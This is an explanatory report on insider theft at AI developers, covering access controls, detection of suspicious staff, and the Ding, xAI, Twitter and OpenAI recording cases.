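For that stage, Anthropic's plan relies more on monitoring than on blocking access. The company intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, among other things. It also plans to research much stronger security against the best-resourced attackers.

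An older list from October 2024, which Anthropic described as non-binding, is closer to RAND's controls. It included several clearance levels for staff, separate compartments for different types of asset, and regular searches for surveillance devices. It also included replacing standing high-level access to weights with temporary access, which employees would get after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Anthropic said at the time that many of the measures were already in place.

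Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets out the company's goals, and its public version omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. All full-time employees receive the complete version, so insiders can still see those details. RAND, by contrast, calls for a company at SL4 to treat significant parts of its weight-security system as sensitive information. How much this difference matters depends on how specific the complete version is.

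### What former staff say about OpenAI

A Reuters investigation in November 2026, carried by NDTV, gives the most detailed public account of employee access inside a leading AI developer. It relies mainly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, and OpenAI disputes parts of it.

Some OpenAI employees began warning about security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and took their concerns to top executives and the board. Several came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the hack of OpenAI's internal messages that year.

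The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace chat system. OpenAI had also not regularly checked the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments where it tests new models, even though employees often modified them.

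OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the weights. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research. One of Reuters' sources confirmed the restriction. According to one source, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August 2026. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of the recording, two months later. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told Reuters that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that recent events showed the security programme "doing its job". After Reuters asked for comment,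 OpenAI announced that it was planning another internal "security sprint".

The company's reply does not fully answer the complaint about the code. Keeping the weights elsewhere protects them, but ordinary project code can contain algorithmic insights, and employees could apparently read code they had no need for. The five sources may have reasons to criticise the company, and some of their account describes past practice. But outsiders reached the shared repository as recently as July 2026, when three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there got into some internal systems. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

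Prosecutors' claims about Alfozan illustrate the risk from internal AI assistants. A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool available to OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to NDTV, a member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact with him and wanted to hire him for a new AI company in the kingdom. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

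Anthropic has had similar problems to OpenAI. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records.

### Security against speed

AI research depends on people combining ideas from different parts of a model's development, and many of them come from universities where they discussed their work openly. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of that openness to attract staff and encourage discoveries. Compartments make it harder for staff to share ideas. Even Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach SL5, thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity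 too much.

Competition adds to the pressure. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when the race is so tense. He added that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, even from the country's greatest adversaries.

Many controls slow people down very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be a minimal burden, and think a company could reach ISL3 while still working much like an ordinary business. For weights, RAND argues that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict between security and research, because a researcher who can run an experiment through the interface doesn't need a copy of the weights.

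Speed is also worth less to a company if a competitor can recruit one employee and get a technique that took a year to develop. How much protection this justifies depends on the technique. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before other researchers find them independently, and heavy protection for those would do more harm than good.

Experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about whether a company's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption that strict security measures cause. They mostly agreed on the facts, and neither side generally denied that the disruption would be great or that security was needed. The argument that security slows companies down is therefore strongest against ISL4 and ISL5, whose rules cover travel, home working and private relationships. It is much weaker as a defence of letting most engineers read code for sensitive projects they don't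 work on. Splitting up a shared repository makes it harder for people to reuse each other's code, but this is far less disruptive than moving researchers to a guarded site.

A company also cannot wait for proof that it needs the higher levels, because secure buildings, vetting systems and trusted suppliers can take years to arrange. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need those levels to start planning now.

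A company that acts alone still bears the full cost while its competitors move ahead. Anthropic makes the same point about safety measures in general to explain why it won't commit by itself to its recommendations for the industry. Thiergart suggests that governments change the incentives, for example by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level.

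### What only a government can supply

RAND thought in 2024 that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve SL5. *AI Security Priorities* argues more broadly that states pose threats no single company can handle, and that public money should pay for protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that partnerships of this kind could expand Irregular's market. That is a reason for caution about the call for spending, but less so about the requests for intelligence and vetting, which Irregular could not supply.

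A company sees only what happens on its own systems and premises, but a government may know that a foreign service has begun approaching engineers at several companies, or that a particular recruiter works under a false name. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments give AI developers classified intelligence about who is planning attacks and how. The people consulted for the paper ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

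Companies are similarly limited in vetting applicants. They can check references, qualifications and criminal records, but they cannot search an intelligence agency's files or question an applicant's contacts abroad with any authority. Thiergart considers the existing US clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not American citizens. She would reuse government methods where they fit and build new ones elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Slow clearances also delay intelligence sharing, because someone at the company must be cleared to read what the government sends.

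Government vetting would make a planted or recruited employee less likely, but the other controls would still be needed. Ana Montes passed government vetting and still spied for Cuba for well over a decade from inside the US intelligence community.

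## How thefts are noticed

An employee who passes every check can still steal anything their own permissions cover, and then only detection helps.

### Logs and people

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, Google logged file transfers to services such as Dropbox and Google Drive. It also kept badge scans, login addresses and two-factor checks in one database, which software and human analysts searched for suspicious activity. One alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", fires when someone's badge opens a door in one place while their account connects from another. xAI says it limits transfers out of the company and monitors for unusual downloads, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*.

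| Signal | Where it comes from | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual downloads | Logs | A new project |
| Transfers to a personal account | Logs | Convenience, or keeping a record of one's own work |
| Access outside a person's work | Logs, plus a manager who knows what the work is | Helping another team |
| Heavy copying around a resignation | Logs, plus the leaving date from personnel records | Saving payslips and family photos |
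| Undeclared job or company | People and public records | A side project the employee didn't think worth declaring |
| Tip from a colleague or outsider | People | A grudge or a misunderstanding |

Logs record activity on the company's own systems, but an employee's outside job may leave no trace there. A colleague may know that the employee is raising money for a start-up but not which files they copied. Some signs of theft require both kinds of information, because a log entry only looks odd to someone who knows what the employee does or when they are leaving.

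Resignation is the most convenient signal because it comes with a date. But the employee chooses that date and may have finished copying by then, so checks on departing employees have to cover a long enough period before it.

### Why most alarms are false

Thieves are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are stealing. Its detector catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and four or five thieves.

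- Thieves flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Innocent staff flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 = 49.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 54.45 = about 8 per cent

The detector is worth having because about 1 in 12 flagged employees is a thief, compared with 1 in 1,000 employees overall. But the other eleven have done nothing wrong, so a flag justifies looking more closely at someone but doesn't justify suspending or accusing them.

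The first check after an alarm should therefore be quick and discreet. Investigators can ask a manager whether a project explains the copying, or search the same person's older transfers. Giving every alarm a full week's investigation would take one investigator about a year. This estimate also covers only one run of the detector. If it ran monthly and made new mistakes each time, it would produce about 600 false alarms a year, for the same five thieves.

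Improving the detector's catch rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all five thieves, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to about 9 per cent. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to 47 per cent.

Requiring two signals before anyone investigates works even better in theory. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would flag an average of about 4 thieves and 0.5 innocent people, so 89 per cent of alarms would be real, but they would miss one thief in five. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because someone who moves to a new team will both download more and open unfamiliar folders. A signal from logs and a signal from a person are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

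The 90 and 1 per cent are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to testimony at Ding's trial reported by The Wire China, a news magazine on the Chinese economy. A rule that wrongly flagged one event in a million would still raise six false alarms a day. At that rate, the thousand or so files that Ding uploaded in just under a year come to roughly one event in two million. These figures don't show how often the software was right.

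### Nineteen months at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential material about them. He made his first large upload, of 129 files, to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Within about two months, according to The Wire China, he had uploaded nearly 600 files. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors later identified 2,425 of those as trade secrets.

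Google's transfer monitoring should have caught him, but he copied text into a notes app and uploaded the notes, which removed the author names and folder details the software relied on, as Matt Linton of Google's security team explained to the jury. Looking for access to files unrelated to his work was little help either, because his job entitled him to read much of what he copied.

He also had roles at two other companies and told Google about neither. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent nearly five months in China from that October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan, and applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups. Prosecutors say he gave MiraclePlus a reference in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, using an email account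 he had set up himself.

Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023. He was in China and had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Google's security staff noticed, and because some of the files contained information about employees, they suspected that he was planning to change jobs and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, and Fuller remembered Ding's room as very dark. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

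Google already had information that gave it reason to doubt Ding. At his request, an intern had scanned his badge at the California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding's laptop was connecting from China. The Impossible Location Signal was meant to catch this mismatch, but Google failed to flag it, according to The Wire China. The intern testified that swiping colleagues' badges was not uncommon after Google ordered staff back to the office. If so, there may have been many harmless mismatches, and Ding's could easily have been taken for one of them.

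Google searched Ding's earlier uploads three weeks after the interview and found the whole year of copying. That search would have been more useful than the interview. The evidence had already been in the logs, but nobody had thought they had enough reason to check them.

Google's reason to investigate Ding came from outside the company. On 24 November he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, with a slide about having developed Google's computing platform, and MiraclePlus published a write-up the next day. He resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open many internal documents, some of which he had no permission to see. Late that night someone told Google about the pitch, but The Wire China could not establish who.

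Google cut off his network access within an hour, but he could still use the laptop. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of the exported files, about half an hour before Google locked the machine remotely. The logs recorded the deletions. Google collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI on the 5th, and agents searched his home on the 6th. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the 7th.

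Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". He was judging from outside and with hindsight, and six million events a day are hard to monitor. But Google did not need hindsight to see that it should run a search after the 8 December interview. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still needed about 19 months and a tip to discover it, and a more careful thief would not have advertised as Ding did.

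### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, and by February 2025 they had raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers told the jury that the files were personal notes, and that he had looked for a new career as many Silicon Valley engineers do. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. They argued that he took the documents to build a company, and their experts testified that the material would let him skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer.

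In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours. In June Judge Vince Chhabria denied him an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts in August, largely because of timing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found Ding had formed an intent to make money from the Chinese government only between September and December 2023, months after the uploads. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer that December, when the evidence of intent was stronger. But at a hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage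 charges*, Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and Ding for home confinement, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint, relaying the broadcaster KQED, gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding had 90 days to report to prison, according to the Vietnamese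 news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, which would have run out at the end of November.

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. When his espionage convictions were overturned in August, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

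### What counts as reasonable protection

Ding's lawyers also argued that there were no trade secrets to steal, because Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. Ding's attorney Grant Fondo told the jury that Google had labelled documents incorrectly and that nobody seemed to understand the system.

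Prosecutors, by contrast, said in the indictment that Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. They also cited Google's guards and badges, transfer monitoring, confidentiality agreements and regular training. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets, and they convicted on every theft count.

Many AI companies let staff read far more than they need. The verdict suggests that such wide access doesn't by itself destroy a trade secret, so long as the company also uses contracts, monitoring and controls against outsiders. It doesn't settle the point for other companies, because juries give no reasons and another jury could weigh similar facts differently. But when Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft, he accepted that a rational jury could find Google's protection reasonable. A start-up with equally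 wide access and none of the other measures would have a weaker case.

A company can meet the legal standard for protecting its secrets much more easily than it can prevent theft. Google's precautions were good enough for a conviction, yet an employee still copied documents for a year. A court can punish such theft only if the employee appears before it.

### Seventeen days at xAI

xAI's case against its former engineer Xuechen Li is a civil suit, and no court has ruled on whether he took anything. xAI says it noticed in under three weeks.

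Li joined xAI in February 2024. In June and July 2025, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he sold about $7 million of his shares in two transactions. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the money from the second sale arrived, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. To hide this, he allegedly renamed and compressed files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate confirming that he had returned all company material.

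xAI says it discovered the copying in a routine security review after Li had left. Breached.company's *The $7 Million Betrayal* dates the discovery to 11 August, though the site is not a strong source. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, citing court filings, says Li changed the passwords on important accounts that same day, after xAI sent him a demand letter. xAI says he admitted the theft in a handwritten document, and again in meetings on 14 and 15 August with his lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's suit against him was ongoing in June 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*. That month a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI.

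By xAI's account, its logs worked, whereas Google's had not. The review happened 17 days after the alleged upload and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI, so xAI could still find him, write to him and go to court. On 2 September, the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection, and barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. The judge left room for Li to refuse some of these demands under the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

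The comparison makes xAI look a little better than it should, because Li's alleged copying was easier to notice than Ding's. If the allegations are true, Li copied a lot at once, days before resigning, which is when companies look hardest. Ding spread his copying over a year and resigned nearly eight months after the last of those uploads. A review that went back 90 days from his resignation would have found the 66 files from December and missed the trade secrets. xAI's system also didn't stop the upload, and by 11 August both Li and anything he had taken could have been abroad.

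### AI on both sides

AI models could help investigators notice thefts like Ding's, which Google initially missed. Ding's copying removed the documents' labels but kept their text, and a model that reads uploads might recognise a chip specification without a label. Models can also search public sources in many languages. The MiraclePlus write-up linking Ding to Zhisuan and Google was online for about five weeks before the tip. A regular search for outside companies run by staff with sensitive access might have found it sooner, although such searches also turn up people who only share a name with an employee.

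A model can sort alarms too. If it reviewed the 54 alarms in the earlier example, keeping 90 per cent of the real ones and dismissing 90 per cent of the false ones, investigators would receive about 9 cases instead of 54, and 4 of them would be real. But the model would wrongly clear about one in ten of the thieves the detector had flagged, and if it uses the same logs as the detector it may make the same mistakes. Anthropic already plans to have AI search its logs for worrying behaviour by staff. How well this works will depend largely on whether the model has information the first detector didn't.

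Only about a sixth of the pages Ding uploaded were alleged trade secrets. An insider who asks an AI agent to find the important documents in a large archive can search faster and take less, and a smaller transfer is harder to spot. Agents also make ordinary work look more unusual. When a coding assistant opens hundreds of files to fix one bug, the number of files opened is no longer very useful for judging the person who assigned the task.

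Requests typed to a company-run assistant are a useful record because they sometimes show why someone opened a document, which file logs can't. Prosecutors in the OpenAI recording case, where the defendant has pleaded not guilty, cite searches of this kind. The company has this record only if it keeps the requests and the search happens on its systems. An insider who copies the whole archive first can sort it at home with their own model, and then the company can notice the theft only by detecting the copying.

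## Between discovery and departure

Once a company has good reason to suspect a particular employee, it needs to stop further losses, collect evidence that will stand up in court, and keep the suspect where the police can reach them. These aims conflict because most ways of stopping the losses alert the suspect, who may then leave the country the next day.

### The company's choices

| Step | Will the suspect notice? | Does it work once the suspect is abroad? |
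|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Not if the company is careful | Yes, for the company's own systems |
| Watch quietly | Not if the company is careful | Hardly at all |
| Confront the suspect | Yes | Only if the suspect agrees to talk |
| Cut access | Almost always | Yes |
| Call the police | No | Police can investigate and prosecutors can charge, but nobody can make the arrest |
| Seek a civil court order | Usually | Only against people, companies and property within the court's reach |

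Preserving evidence comes first because it rarely alerts the suspect. The company copies logs, emails and badge records before routine deletion removes them, and copies the work laptop if it can do so unnoticed. Disconnecting the suspect from the network does not protect files on the laptop. Linwei Ding deleted thousands of files from his after Google had disconnected him.

A company can search its own systems and premises but not an employee's home or phone. The recorder that OpenAI found in a conference room on 30 September 2026 held encrypted data that investigators could not read, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), said the company used its own AI models to work out what the device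 was, where it came from and who had planted it. The recordings that prosecutors rely on came from the suspect's personal laptop, which the company had no power to seize.

The company must next decide whether to confront the employee or keep watching. Most people an alarm flags are innocent and can often explain themselves in a few minutes, so an early conversation is fairer to them. It may also persuade a guilty employee to return the files. But it warns that employee that time is short, and the company can't undo the warning.

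The harm from waiting depends on what the employee can still take. An employee who is copying model weights slowly enough to get around an egress limit gets closer to a complete copy every day, so the company has to stop the transfer, though it can make the interruption look like a technical fault. If the employee uploaded chip designs last month, most of the damage is already done, so the company can watch for another week with little further harm and may learn where the files went.

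Cutting access protects the company wherever the suspect is, but it also alerts the suspect. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, for what it called a breach of trust. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He believes the company fired him for raising safety concerns, which it denies. That same autumn OpenAI kept Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer it suspected of planting the recorder, in his job for nine days. Immediate removal suits a company that only wants someone out of the building, but it can ruin the chance of an arrest.

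An employer cannot take a suspect's passport or keep them in the country, so it must rely on the government to make an arrest. To get an arrest warrant, US investigators must show a judge probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a particular crime. An unusual download with several innocent explanations won't be enough. A company that calls the FBI early gets help gathering evidence but loses some control over timing, because agents may want the suspect to carry on as normal until the warrant is ready.

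The company can also sue in civil court without having to prove a crime. A judge can order a former employee to hand over devices and stay away from a competitor, as one did with Xuechen Li in xAI's case. The company normally has to notify the other side first, which warns them. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge have officers seize stolen material without notice, but the seizure order doesn't stop the person who held it from traveling.

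Civil suits work best when the people and companies involved stay in the country. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over former employees in a federal court in San Jose, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). OpenAI alleges that a man who worked there for six months before returning to Apple sent dozens of prototype documents to his personal phone numbers. Whichever company is right, Apple will still be within the court's reach when the court rules.

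### Two employees at Twitter

In 2015 Twitter confronted Ali Alzabarah, an engineer and Saudi citizen, before anyone was ready to arrest him, and he left the country within a day. His job helping to keep the site running gave him wide access to its systems. Prosecutors allege that he opened more than 6,000 users' accounts without authorisation between May and November that year, according to the San Francisco Examiner. They say he and a colleague were helping Saudi officials who wanted information about the kingdom's critics.

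On 2 December managers accused Alzabarah, took his laptop, put him on leave and had him escorted out. BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter* reconstructs the hours that followed, mostly from the FBI's complaint. At 5:17 p.m. he called a contact, who picked him up about two hours later. Between 7:20 and 9:26 p.m. the two men made three calls to a Saudi official and three to the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. The consul general called Alzabarah back shortly after midnight. Early that morning Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter.

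Twitter had protected its data properly, since he no longer had a laptop or access to the building. But investigators starting from nothing probably could not have built a case and obtained a warrant overnight. Prosecutors charged him almost four years later. By then they believed he was in Saudi Arabia, according to Fox59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*. He later ran an offshoot of the crown prince's charitable foundation, and did not respond to BuzzFeed News' request for comment.

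The colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. He left the company in May 2015 and moved to Seattle. In 2018 FBI agents came to his home to ask about a $100,000 payment from a Saudi official. While they waited, he allegedly went downstairs and printed a fake contract to explain the payment, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*. Agents arrested him in Seattle in November 2019.

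A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received a sentence of more than three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the charge over the false document in Seattle, where he made it, not in California. Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026), concerns only that charge.

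Abouammo was also warned, by an FBI visit, and stayed in the country though he had about a year in which to leave. Twitter's confrontation of Alzabarah alone therefore does not explain why only Alzabarah fled. Abouammo was an American citizen with a wife and three children in the Seattle area. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen, and a prosecutor told the Seattle court there was evidence that the Saudi government had helped him flee. Confrontation is therefore most dangerous when the suspect has a country to go to and officials there willing to arrange the journey.

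### The OpenAI recording case

Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's flight when they opposed bail for Alfozan, who is also a Saudi citizen. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The account below comes mostly from prosecutors and OpenAI, and no court has tested it.

- Mid-August to 16 September 2026: Alfozan allegedly uses an internal AI agent to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars.
- 28 September: He allegedly plugs the recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room that he has no permission to enter. The room has no camera, but cameras nearby film him close to it nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times.
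- 30 September: OpenAI's security staff find the recorder during a routine sweep.
- The following days: OpenAI puts a camera in the room and films him looking behind the television, according to ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*, from the Israeli news site. Staff also find an unattended bag containing his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.
- 8 October: Prosecutors ask the court to keep the case secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket* quotes their fear that he will "flee the United States sooner" if he hears of it.
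- 9 October: The FBI arrests Alfozan, and OpenAI dismisses him the same day.
- 10 October: His wife and three-month-old son leave for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.
- 12 October: The family's original one-way flight to Riyadh via Istanbul departs.
- 13 October: The court unseals the case, and Alfozan appears before a judge for the first time.
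- 19 October: The judge refuses bail.
- 24 November: The same judge orders his release on a $1 million bond.

OpenAI's nine days of waiting produced footage of someone checking behind the television where the recorder was hidden, and a second device beside Alfozan's wallet. This is the evidence that most directly ties him to the recorder, which could otherwise have belonged to anyone who had been in the room. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, said the search and arrest surprised his client, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. If so, the company had kept its suspicions quiet while Alfozan was still coming to work.

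Waiting was risky because an employee whom OpenAI suspected of bugging its executives kept his job and could still enter its buildings. It is unclear whether the company left the first recorder in place as bait, which would have meant moving sensitive meetings elsewhere without making him suspicious. The company was lucky with the timing. He was arrested three days before his flight, and if the sweep had taken place two weeks later, the company would have found the device after he had left.

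The choice of charge also helped. Prosecutors accused Alfozan of intercepting conversations, which they could support with the device and the footage. A trade-secret charge would have required them to show that he had taken particular information and that it qualified as secret, but the device's encryption hid whatever it had captured. The interception charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

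#### What each side says he was doing

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. They argue that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They say the member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that he replied "100", meaning he agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until he fully owned his shares. The filing describes notes suggesting that he planned to collect the devices before leaving.

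The volume of recordings is harder to explain away. At the November hearing, prosecutors said one of his devices held 540. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relaying the Financial Times, mentions an allegation of more than 160 hours of audio. Prosecutors say it covers dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. The recorder behind the television cannot have captured all of this, because by the prosecutors' dates it had been there only about two days when staff found it. Prosecutors will therefore have to show how he made the other recordings.

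His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and the hardware gives that account some support. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but a Justice Department photograph shows that the casing has the name of Seeed Studio on it, a company that sells electronic parts to hobbyists. Still, an interest in gadgets doesn't explain why anyone would hide one in a room where they had no business. In a statement after the arrest, Pernik asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

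The one-way ticket is consistent with both accounts. Pernik calls the flight "prepaid", but as of mid-October neither the reason for the trip nor the booking date was public. Alfozan was about to start two months of parental leave, and his extended family lives in Saudi Arabia, so a long visit with a new baby would not be unusual. He also had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, which his lawyers cite as proof that he meant to stay in America. To attend, he would have had to fly back within 25 days, in the middle of his leave, so a return booking would considerably strengthen their argument. Proof that he bought the ticket before 30 September would show only that he was not fleeing because of the discovery, and he would still have been out of reach in Riyadh.

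### The argument over bail

A federal judge may detain a defendant before trial only if no conditions of release would reasonably ensure the defendant's return to court and the safety of others. In October prosecutors argued that no conditions would ensure Alfozan's return. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026) quotes their filing, which cites his "ample resources", at least two Saudi bank accounts and apparent support from a foreign government. He had lost his job, and his wife and son had left. The United States also has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

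The defence pointed to Alfozan's 15 years in America and offered $1 million in assets and an ankle monitor. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles wrote to the court, offering to pay whatever bail the judge set and promising not to issue him any travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune.

The promise about documents addresses a weakness in bail, since a defendant's government can replace a passport that a judge has taken away. The offer of money is much less reassuring. Bail deters flight by making the defendant lose something if he runs, and Alfozan would have lost nothing if Saudi Arabia had paid. The offer also came from the consulate whose head had spoken to Alzabarah the night before he left in 2015.

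Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because of a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back," Tse said, adding that the case would then go away.

Five weeks later Tse changed his mind. By then prosecutors had admitted that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, The Times of Israel reported. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times, which drew on The New York Times. The narrow charge had made a quick arrest possible, but Tse held that a case limited to intercepted conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

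Under the new terms, Alfozan pays $500,000 himself and three long-standing friends guarantee the other half. If he flees, his friends owe the money, which gives him a personal reason to stay that the consulate's offer lacked. He must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and remain within the Northern District of California. The monitor only tracks his location, and San Francisco's international airport is inside the district, so if he tried to fly out, agents would have to reach him before the plane took off.

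Most of the facts that made Alfozan a flight risk in October had not changed. His wife and son were reportedly still abroad, and he still had a possible job in Riyadh. But the strength of the government's wider case had changed, which affects the risk because a defendant facing at most five years has less reason to flee than one facing an espionage charge. Prosecutors have not dropped the wider suspicion, and one of them, Nick Parker, told the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Prosecutors warned in October that more serious charges might follow. If they file any, the assessment behind his release will change again.

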